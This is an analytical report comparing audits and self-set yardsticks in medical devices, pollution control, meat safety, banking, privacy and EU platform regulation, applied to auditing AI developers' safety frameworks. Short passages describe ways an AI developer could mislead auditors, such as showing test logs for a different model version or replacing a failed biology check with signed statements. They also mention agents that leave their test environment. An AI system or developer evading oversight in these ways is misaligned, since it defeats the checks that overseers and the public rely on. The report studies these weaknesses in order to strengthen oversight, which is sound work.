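The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required the implants to be approved by a *notified body*, a private company that a government designates to assess medical devices. PIP used a route in which the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, examined the design documents and PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance.

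In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone, which wasn't approved for medical use. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that the company had hidden this from TÜV Rheinland, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

PIP's written specification called for an approved medical gel, and an implant made that way would have been a legitimate product. The visits failed because the auditors relied on evidence that PIP had time to prepare. A stricter specification wouldn't have helped, since PIP would have broken that too.

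Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what TÜV Rheinland, as the notified body, had been obliged to check. In February 2017, the court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, they had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet their obligations.

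This rule works well against carelessness, which tends to leave evidence, but badly against a firm that prepares for each visit, because auditors must look harder only after they see something suspicious. The judges left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

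The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applicable since 2021, made them compulsory. Notified bodies must still audit firms at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also arrive unannounced and test samples from the production line or finished stock against the approved design. They can also take samples from the market. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a firm bought match the number of devices it made. PIP would have struggled to pass this last check because it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

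AI developers could mislead an auditor in a similar way, by showing the test log for one version of a model while customers use another. In Alder's case, the equivalent of drawing a sample would be for an auditor to run the quiz on the version customers are using that day.

### Certification compared with a framework audit

The best comparison is with Illinois, which will require the first compulsory audits of safety frameworks in 2028.

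| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Illinois audit | Which has the stronger independent anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects the firm must address | Required elements and a reference list of 38 controls | Ten topics on catastrophic risk | Illinois, for severe risks |
| How safe is safe enough | The firm decides | The developer decides | Neither |
| Who checks the auditor | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Nobody approves the choice | Certification |
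| Auditor's other work for the client | No consulting on AI, security, data protection or risk | No "financial interest", which the Act doesn't define | Certification |
| Access | The certifier can refuse to audit without sensitive material | A legal right to all materials reasonably necessary | Illinois |
| Direct tests of the product | Not required | Not required | Neither |
| When the auditor finds a serious problem | The firm must fix it to get or keep the certificate | The report must describe it and recommend improvements | Certification |
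| What the public sees | A certificate | A summary and a redacted report | Illinois |
| Penalty | Loss of a voluntary certificate | Up to $3 million per repeat violation, if the state sues | Illinois |

Certification has stronger rules about the auditor than Illinois does, but Illinois has stronger rules about the subject of the audit and makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. In both, the client chooses and pays its auditor, and the accreditation body is the only outside check on how that affects the auditor's judgment.

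The paint factory's certifier can ask about a permit limit that a regulator set. The American state laws give Alder's certifier no comparable limit for how safe is safe enough, although the EU's AI Act offers somewhat more.

Alder could combine the two kinds of audit by making its safety framework part of its certified management system. The certifier would then have to check whether Alder followed the framework, because the audit criteria include a client's own documents. The auditor would be accredited and would return every year. If Alder limited the certification's scope to its business products, the framework might still fall outside it, and the certifier would have to decide whether that scope left out a significant risk.

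## Do firms with certified management systems perform better?

Some do, but the gains researchers have found are modest and seem to depend on whether a firm uses its management system in practice and whether regulators monitor it.

Most of the evidence comes from American factories. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of the toxic chemicals that factories release, so researchers can compare firms that joined a programme with firms that didn't.

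### Why a simple comparison misleads

Firms choose whether to certify, and the ones that do may differ from the rest in ways the certificate didn't cause. This is the *selection problem*. Suppose paint factories with an ISO 14001 certificate lose an average of 300 tonnes of solvent a year, and those without one lose 500. The certificate may not explain the difference, because the managers who got one may be those who already cared about reducing solvent losses, in which case their factories would have lost 300 tonnes anyway.

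Selection can also work in the other direction. A factory with a bad record may want a certificate to reassure its customers. Certified factories would then look worse than the others even if certification had helped them.

Researchers can compare changes in firms' performance instead of levels. If certified factories cut their losses from 330 tonnes to 300 while uncertified ones went from 550 to 500, both groups improved by about 9%, and the certificate probably did nothing. Changes can mislead too, because a factory that had a large spill last year will usually look better this year whatever it does. Researchers also compare firms with similar starting points, follow the same firm before and after it is certified, or estimate which firms were likely to seek certification and adjust for that. Differences that nobody measured, such as how much a plant manager cares about preventing losses,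 can still bias all of these methods.

A customer choosing a supplier can ignore selection, because if careful firms are the ones that certify, the certificate identifies them even if certification changes nothing. A legislature has to account for selection, because a mandate removes it. Once Illinois requires every large AI developer to have an audit, having had one will no longer distinguish the careful developers. The requirement will then be useful only for what it changes in developers' behaviour and what readers learn from the reports.

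The answer depends heavily on the comparison, as three studies show: *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox), *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) and *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash).

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Members of the industry's programme and non-members | Toxic emissions |
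| King and colleagues | 7,899 manufacturing facilities, 1995–2001, of which 7% eventually certified | Facilities with and without a management system, and with and without a certificate | Toxic waste generated |
| Potoski and Prakash | 3,709 large sources of air pollution, of which 151 had certified by the end of 2001 | Certified and uncertified facilities, adjusted for how likely each was to certify | Time spent in breach of air pollution rules |

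The first two studies weight each chemical by its toxicity and score each facility relative to others of similar size in the same industry.

### A programme that never expelled anyone

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a decade in which public opinion of the industry had collapsed. A major cause was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association required every member to join the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices.

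Responsible Care worked much like a voluntary safety framework. The association chose the topics, and each company set its own targets and decided how to meet them. For example, the code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox note, a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year, no outsider had to check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

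King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation (the typical spread between similar facilities) per year. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are therefore fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but less confident that it slowed them down.

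Compared with 1987–1989, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after Responsible Care started, while members' rate rose by less than two. Because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, a before-and-after comparison of members alone could easily have made the programme look like a success.

Companies with higher emissions than their peers were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these companies gain the most from looking like everybody else, because membership gives them some protection if something goes wrong.

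The study's main weakness is that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models also explain only a small part of why some firms improved faster than others.

An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes, and that a new security programme came with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the self-regulation programme.

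### Does the certificate add anything to the system?

ISO 14001 certification involves an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked. But according to *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020), the vast majority of facilities that adopt an environmental management system don't have it certified. Comparing certified factories with all others doesn't show whether any benefit comes from the system or from the certificate.

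King and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having a working management system from the effect of being certified. They counted a facility as having a working system if it told the EPA that its pollution cuts had come from sources such as internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme. Facilities with a system did better the following year by 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a facility in the middle of its peer group to about the 53rd percentile. The estimate for certification was 0.06, but it did not meet their strict threshold for statistical significance.

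The two estimates are close, so they are weak evidence that the system works and the certificate doesn't. The second is about twice its standard error, which is roughly the threshold for significance at the more common 5% level. The researchers warn against treating a lack of significance as evidence of no effect, since most facilities had been certified only recently. Their measure of a working system also misses facilities that had one but had no recent pollution cuts to report.

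The researchers have stronger evidence about which facilities get certified. Certified facilities generated more toxic waste than similar uncertified ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, which puts a typical certified facility at about the 43rd percentile for performance on waste. Facilities were also more likely to certify if their likely buyers were far away or abroad, or had long-term ties to them. The researchers conclude that firms use the certificate to show buyers that they are working on their environmental performance, which buyers can't see for themselves.

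That is useful information, but it doesn't show that a firm is better than others. To explain why, the researchers borrow an economic model of education. In that model, a college diploma can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, as long as less productive workers find it too hard to be worth getting. A management standard that helps weak performers improve gives them a good reason to certify too, so the more it helps them, the less its certificate may distinguish them from strong performers.

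The same could happen with AI developers. In the earlier example, a developer with adequate safeguards could stand out by choosing a demanding audit. If the audit also helped weaker developers fix their problems, those developers would have a reason to choose it too. The public might end up safer, but a reader would learn less from a developer's choice of that audit alone.

### Certified firms and the law

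Potoski and Prakash studied legal compliance rather than pollution, measuring the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as breaking air pollution rules. They estimate that certification cut this share by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months out of 24. This is a substantial improvement, since the average facility spent almost three months in breach. However, given the margin of error, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than three months.

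They dealt with selection by estimating how likely each facility was to certify, based on its size, inspections, past compliance and other characteristics, and then adjusting the comparison. The adjustment relies partly on an assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. They defend this by arguing that American air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not quantities. The assumption seems doubtful, since a plant that emits more probably has more equipment that can fail. They report that their results hold without it, but the adjustment then depends on the mathematical form of the model.

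Regulatory compliance is a good outcome to measure because ISO 14001 doesn't require a firm to show that its compliance has improved, and the regulators who decided whether a facility was in breach had no stake in whether certification appeared to work.

In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. King and colleagues found no clear effect of certification on pollution, but they don't think the two results conflict, because Potoski and Prakash didn't separate the effect of the certificate from that of the management system. The 2005 estimate may therefore include the benefit of having a system at all.

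### Firms that hold the certificate but neglect the system

An average can hide firms that gained nothing from certification. Aravind and Christmann (2011) measured how well certified facilities had put ISO 14001 into practice. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found that firms that had invested little time or money in maintaining their systems did no better environmentally than firms that had never adopted the standard.

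Selection is a problem here as well, because managers who maintain a system carefully might have cut pollution without it. But the neglectful firms were all certified, so passing the certifier's audit didn't guarantee that a firm took the system seriously. The public sees the same certificate for both kinds of firm, whereas an audit report like the one Illinois requires could at least help readers tell them apart.

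Later work hasn't settled whether certification helps on average. Nemati (2019) lists four studies, published between 2005 and 2015, that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, and others that found one. One of the four, Darnall and Sides (2008), is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Nemati suggests that researchers had overlooked how much a facility pollutes to begin with. Heavy polluters might certify mainly to calm the public and attract fewer inspections, in which case an average over all facilities would combine some that certified for very different reasons.

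### Injuries, and the role of inspectors

Workplace safety is closer to what AI developers are trying to manage. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with matched companies that didn't. The adopters were more likely to stay in business and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising. Matching can't account for differences that don't show up in company records, such as a new manager with plans to expand.

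Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard. Combining certifiers' records with US government injury data, they found that safer workplaces were more likely to certify and that injuries fell further after certification. This is probably the most encouraging evidence that checking a firm's safety management makes it safer, although researchers can't rule out that some of these workplaces would have improved anyway.

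In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when American industrial facilities followed through on commitments to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation is poorly suited to reforming the worst firms.

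Other findings fit with this. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that facilities were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification if regulators inspected them more often. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared countries and found that the effect of the standard depends on how strict national regulation is. King, looking back on his field, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

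California's attorney general can sue an AI developer that breaks its framework, but a lawsuit after something has gone wrong is different from regular inspections of the developer and its competitors.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

The factories' emissions were easy to count because they happened all the time. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they thought accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. The Bhopal accident had helped to prompt Responsible Care, but even a very good result on emissions wouldn't have shown that the programme made another Bhopal less likely, because a factory can lose less solvent by putting lids on its tanks and still be just as likely to explode.

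Researchers could count AI developers' smaller, more frequent failures, such as skipped tests or agents that leave their test environment. But a developer with better monitoring will notice and report more of these failures, and so look worse than a careless one. King and Lenox worried about the same problem with emissions. Nobody yet knows how well small failures predict catastrophic ones.

There are also too few developers to detect whether audits improve compliance. Suppose half of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks were audited, and their compliance varied as much as that of the facilities Potoski and Prakash studied. The audited and unaudited groups would have to differ by about 35 percentage points before a standard test could distinguish the difference from chance. The average facility in that study was in breach only 11% of the time, so even audits that eliminated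 every breach wouldn't produce a detectable difference. Researchers could get more data by comparing individual models or months instead of companies, but one company's models share the same managers and habits, so they don't count as independent cases.

Some of the evidence may carry over better to AI developers. King and colleagues found that firms wanted certificates when customers couldn't see their practices, and AI developers' customers can't see how they run their safety tests. The difference between using a management system and merely having one probably exists in any industry, since it depends on whether managers take the system seriously.

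The measure of performance would be the hardest part of this research to reproduce for AI developers. Potoski and Prakash measured how long facilities were in breach of air pollution law, which the facilities couldn't rewrite. A similar study of AI developers would probably have to count breaches of their own safety frameworks, so a developer could improve its score by promising less.

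## How have self-written plans and yardsticks worked in other regulated industries?

Results have been mixed in pollution control, meat safety, banking, privacy and social media, where governments have required firms to write their own plans or measure their own risks. Firms did better when they had little to gain from a weak plan or when someone else measured the results, and worse when they could choose an easier yardstick that saved them money.

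### Pollution plans with no set target

Several American states passed laws that made factories write plans for preventing pollution, a clear example of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether plants required by law to write plans cut their toxic releases more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer toxic chemicals. She used the same yearly reports of toxic releases as much of the research on ISO 14001. Plants subject to the laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less solvent instead of capturing the fumes.

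Selection bias is less of a problem here than in the certification studies, because state legislatures decided which factories had to write plans. But states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution, such as stricter inspections.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates the effect of state pollution prevention programmes on individual factories, using differences in when states adopted the programmes and what the programmes contained. It reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

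Both studies rely on figures the factories reported themselves. The working paper *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A fall in reported pollution might therefore partly reflect a change in reporting.

Even so, this is the most encouraging of the five cases, partly because of the incentives. Massachusetts, for example, didn't make factories carry out their plans, so a factory risked nothing by listing an ambitious project. The federal reporting system provided an independent check by making every factory count its releases of a common list of chemicals, so even a factory with a feeble plan couldn't choose which releases to count.

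### Meat plants and the *Salmonella* limit

The US Department of Agriculture relied partly on the hazard plans that meat and poultry plants wrote for themselves, but it also tested raw meat for *Salmonella* and set limits based on the industry's average contamination. For ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could test positive.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, repeatedly failed these tests. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*, the USDA gave the company until 25 October 1999 to show that its hazard controls were adequate or that it had come into compliance. Supreme Beef promised to get below 7.5% within 180 days but didn't explain how. The USDA then decided to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant because American companies can't sell uninspected meat. The company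 sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave.

Supreme Beef had a hazard plan, but the USDA's tests, which didn't depend on anything the company had written, gave reason to doubt it. An audit that only compared the company's conduct with its plan might have found nothing wrong.

Supreme Beef won in the district court and again on appeal, in the Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). According to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), the judges accepted that the *Salmonella* was already in the meat when it arrived at the plant. The law let the USDA act against insanitary conditions in the plant but not against the characteristics of raw materials. Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001) reported that the court also held that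 *Salmonella*, unlike a deadlier strain of *E. coli*, didn't automatically make raw meat illegal to sell.

The ruling makes some sense, since a company that only grinds beef can't clean up a slaughterhouse. But it can choose its suppliers, and the limit gave it a reason to choose cleaner ones.

The USDA kept testing after the ruling, but failing the tests could no longer close a plant by itself. Food Engineering reported that if a plant failed two sets of samples, the department would immediately review the plant's food safety systems in depth and identify corrections. This meant examining the plant's own plan, and the USDA had to find a breach of some other legal requirement before it could act.

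The USDA had a good independent standard but, according to the court, no legal authority to enforce it. New York's new office under the RAISE Act could have the same problem if it tried to set safety levels.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with *capital*, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. Capital costs banks more than deposits or debt, so they usually prefer to hold less of it.

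Under the simplest rules, regulators assign a *risk weight* to each type of loan. If loans to companies have a weight of 100%, a bank that lends companies €100 million has €100 million of *risk-weighted assets*. With a minimum requirement of 8%, it needs €8 million of capital. But if a safe company and a shaky one have the same weight, the rule encourages the bank to lend to the shaky one, because the bank can charge it more interest while holding the same capital.

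Basel II, an international agreement, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Supervisors had to approve the models first, and a formula set by regulators turned each estimate into a risk weight. The argument was that banks know their borrowers better than any regulator does, and the same reasoning is used to support letting AI developers write their own safety frameworks.

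*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) tested how well model-based regulation worked in Germany. Because German banks adopted the models in stages, the study could compare loans made under the model-based approach with loans made under the older rules. It also used data on individual loans to check the banks' predictions against what happened.

In the estimates they used for regulatory purposes, banks understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a bank's model predicted that 100 out of 10,000 borrowers would default, 150 to 200 actually would. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the older rules, even though they had lower risk weights.

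Innocent errors could also make estimates too low, but two other findings make that explanation less likely. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues also report that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

Banking is a worrying precedent for AI because it had safeguards that AI developers' thresholds lack. Supervisors approved the banks' risk models, and thousands of defaults each year provided a check on the predictions. The banks still reported too little risk. In their plain-language summary, Behn and colleagues argue for simpler, more transparent rules.

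#### How the output floor limits the gain

In December 2017, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, agreed on an *output floor*. When a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Countries are phasing the floor in.

Suppose a bank has €100 million of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights. The floor is then €72.5 million, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €5.8 million, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

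| Risk-weighted assets according to the bank's models | Capital needed without the floor | Capital needed with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| €80 million | €6.4 million | €6.4 million |
| €60 million | €4.8 million | €5.8 million |
| €40 million | €3.2 million | €5.8 million |

Without the floor, a bank that lowers its estimate from €80 million to €60 million saves €1.6 million of capital, and going down to €40 million saves another €1.6 million. With the floor, the first reduction saves only €0.6 million and the second saves nothing.

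The floor doesn't make the models more accurate. A bank whose true figure is €90 million can still report €75 million if the floor is below that. The floor also brings back some of the original problem, because a bank with very safe loans may need the same capital as one with riskier loans, and so has less reason to lend safely. Regulators accepted this because the floor, a cruder yardstick that the bank doesn't control, limits how much a bank can gain from making its own model optimistic.

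### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The final order, from 2012, required Facebook to have a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and to get an independent assessment of it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

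PwC's assessment of the two years to 11 February 2017 stated that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information, according to Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). But Facebook had learned in 2015 that the developer of a quiz app had sold data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) pointed out that Facebook learned this during the period PwC had covered.

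#### Who chose the criteria

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes how Google and Facebook were assessed under FTC orders. The orders called for an assessment without defining one in detail, and both companies chose an *attestation*, in which management selects the criteria and makes assertions about its own programme. The assessor then looks for evidence that supports those assertions. PwC described Facebook's criteria as "company-specific criteria" that management had developed. Gray calls such assessments potentially circular, because the assessor certifies the programme based on management's own assertion that it is reasonable.

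Gray's analysis of Google's privacy assessments shows how little a company's self-written standards can require. The assessments checked seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it, and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed these partly by finding a published privacy policy and training for some employees. A company could meet all seven points and still share its users' data with anyone.

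Gray thinks the FTC could have demanded more without new powers. Professional standards bar criteria that leave out factors that would change the conclusion, and she quotes the rule in ISAE 3000 against criteria that mislead intended readers. She argues that the assessors should have mapped where users' data went, checked executives' public promises, and taken account of violations the company already knew about. The accounting profession already had detailed privacy criteria in its *Generally Accepted Privacy Principles*, but using them was optional, and neither company's assessment followed them.

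She worked from heavily redacted reports, so the assessors may have done more than she could see. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she had worked at the FTC and later joined DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But anyone can check her main point about who selected the criteria.

#### Replacing a control that failed

PwC sometimes found problems. Facebook let device manufacturers build their own versions of its app, and was supposed to check that these had the right privacy settings. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook gave PwC little evidence of having verified what the manufacturers told it. PwC warned that this lack of monitoring made it harder to detect badly implemented privacy settings.

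Facebook then changed the control, as the order allowed. The new version required manufacturers to agree to Facebook's data use policy, but not to validate that they complied with it. In the next two assessments, PwC tested this control and listed no exceptions.

Alder, the invented AI developer, could do the same. If an auditor found that Alder couldn't prove it had run its biology quiz on every model, Alder could replace the quiz with a rule that every project manager must sign a statement about biological safety. It could then pass that part of its next audit by showing the signed statements.

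#### What the regulator saw and did

EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained the FTC's emails, reported that agency staff had questioned the scope of both the 2015 and the 2017 assessments. In one email, staff complained that PwC hadn't shown "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions" on its privacy programme. This mattered because Facebook had bought companies with their own large stores of user data, such as WhatsApp.

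PwC (2018) wrote its report solely for Facebook's management and the FTC. In principle, company-written criteria can be suitable for expert readers like these. But their expertise only helps if they act when something is missing, and the clean opinions continued until the scandal.

A clean assessment can also make a regulator less likely to act. Gray cites an FTC commissioner who argued, in a case about another company, that the agency shouldn't fault a firm's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If this view had prevailed, a company could have defended itself to its regulator by citing an assessment based on its own criteria.

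In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order. Assessors must now do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and can't rely primarily on what management asserts. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The order also sets a few specific criteria itself, including limits on how Facebook uses phone numbers that people provide for security.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

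The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing parallel to Illinois's audit law. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the Act and with any codes of conduct they have signed.

Many duties in the EU's Digital Services Act are general. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" way and suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to public health and civic debate. Someone has to decide what these terms mean before an auditor can check whether a platform has complied.

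#### The platform's benchmarks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for the audits, requires the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. An auditor who thinks the platform meets its benchmarks but has concerns about the benchmarks themselves should conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

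Platforms have a large say in what counts as a pass, but the Commission doesn't let them influence the auditor's methods, tests or samples. It also requires auditors to give reasonable assurance.

According to Deloitte, which carries out some of these audits, the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own. Many audit firms and platforms had asked for this late change during the consultation.

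The rules aren't entirely consistent, however. For systemic risks, they also require auditors to examine whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its precautions are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Auditors can't judge the adequacy of either from the platform's own benchmarks alone.

#### What the first auditors did

The first 19 audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024, and three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook were mostly the text of the law, plus "management's definition" where there was one. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY wouldn't give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's job.

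Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content once they reached seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers, but the public knows about it only because of the audit.

He argues that auditors misread their job. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the Act, which means interpreting it, and a delegated regulation can't change that. Different auditors might reach different interpretations, as lower courts do, but he thinks this would help establish what the law requires. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, is less comfortable with this variation and compares it to financial auditors working without standard processes or definitions. Both criticisms can be right, because auditors' interpretations are better than the platform's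 own, and a common standard would be better still.

Audits under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly checked procedures. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found that auditors looked at whether platforms had documented a risk process and linked each risk to a precaution. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but didn't say that a particular launch should have had an assessment, which would have required them to define "critical".

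The auditors had reasons for caution. There were no settled benchmarks for systemic risk, and an auditor who gave a clear opinion might face legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed. The industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised members that in many cases they should not reach conclusions on duties the Commission was already investigating. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no opinion on parts of Articles 34 and 35. Holznagel finds no basis for these gaps in the Act. The gaps leave readers without an outside opinion in the cases where they have most reason to want one.

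#### The auditor that X replaced

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI gave opinions even where the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. It also made some general duties concrete, for instance by using readability tests to check whether X's terms were in clear language.

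X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, it hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The rules allow platforms to change auditors, and some EU audit regimes require such changes to keep auditors independent. But Albert reasonably sees X's choice as a way to replace a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgment.

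#### Did the audits find anything?

They found a lot, despite these problems. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms with a negative opinion overall | 84% | 83% |

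The last row looks much worse than the others because, under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform met a hundred other duties. This stops a platform from hiding a breach behind good results elsewhere, but it also means the overall opinion barely distinguishes a careless platform from one with a minor lapse.

The rule's effect also depends on the auditor. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusions on individual duties in the second round, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position but received no overall opinion.

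Auditors were toughest where the duty was specific. In the second round, 43% of the reports were negative on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check whether the notice went out and whether it mentioned the ways to challenge the decision. On systemic risks, KPMG found many "positive with comments" conclusions and attributed them to the broad and subjective interpretation of the articles. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in the reputation of these audits, but this finding is unfavorable to them.

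The fall in negative conclusions probably reflects some real improvement, but it could also reflect new platforms joining, X's change of auditor, or platforms learning which benchmarks pass. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified platforms' transparency data, a much simpler task than judging systemic risk.

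The Commission has started to supply some of the missing benchmarks. In July 2025, it published guidelines on protecting minors, which say, for example, that asking users to declare their own age isn't enough. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) suggests that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks and explain any departures from them, and that auditors could challenge those explanations. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors can cite them instead of relying on the platform's own definition.

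### The pattern across the five cases

| Case | What the firm wrote | Independent anchor | What happened to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | A plan to prevent pollution | Reports on a common list of chemicals | It stayed in place |
| Meat | A hazard plan and its control limits | The USDA's *Salmonella* limit | A court stopped the USDA from closing plants over it |
| Banking | Estimates of borrowers' risk | Supervisors' approval, then a floor based on standard weights | Regulators strengthened it |
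| Facebook | The privacy controls and the criteria | Almost none until 2019 | The FTC added testing rules and a say over the assessor |
| Online platforms | Benchmarks for general duties | The Act's specific duties and the Commission's enforcement | The Commission is adding guidelines |

How much a firm gains from a lenient yardstick seems to matter more than whether the firm wrote it. A Massachusetts factory gained little by writing an unambitious plan. A German bank could hold less capital for each borrower it rated as safer, and banks with more to gain understated their risks more. AI developers seem closer to the banks, because a higher threshold can let them release a model months earlier.

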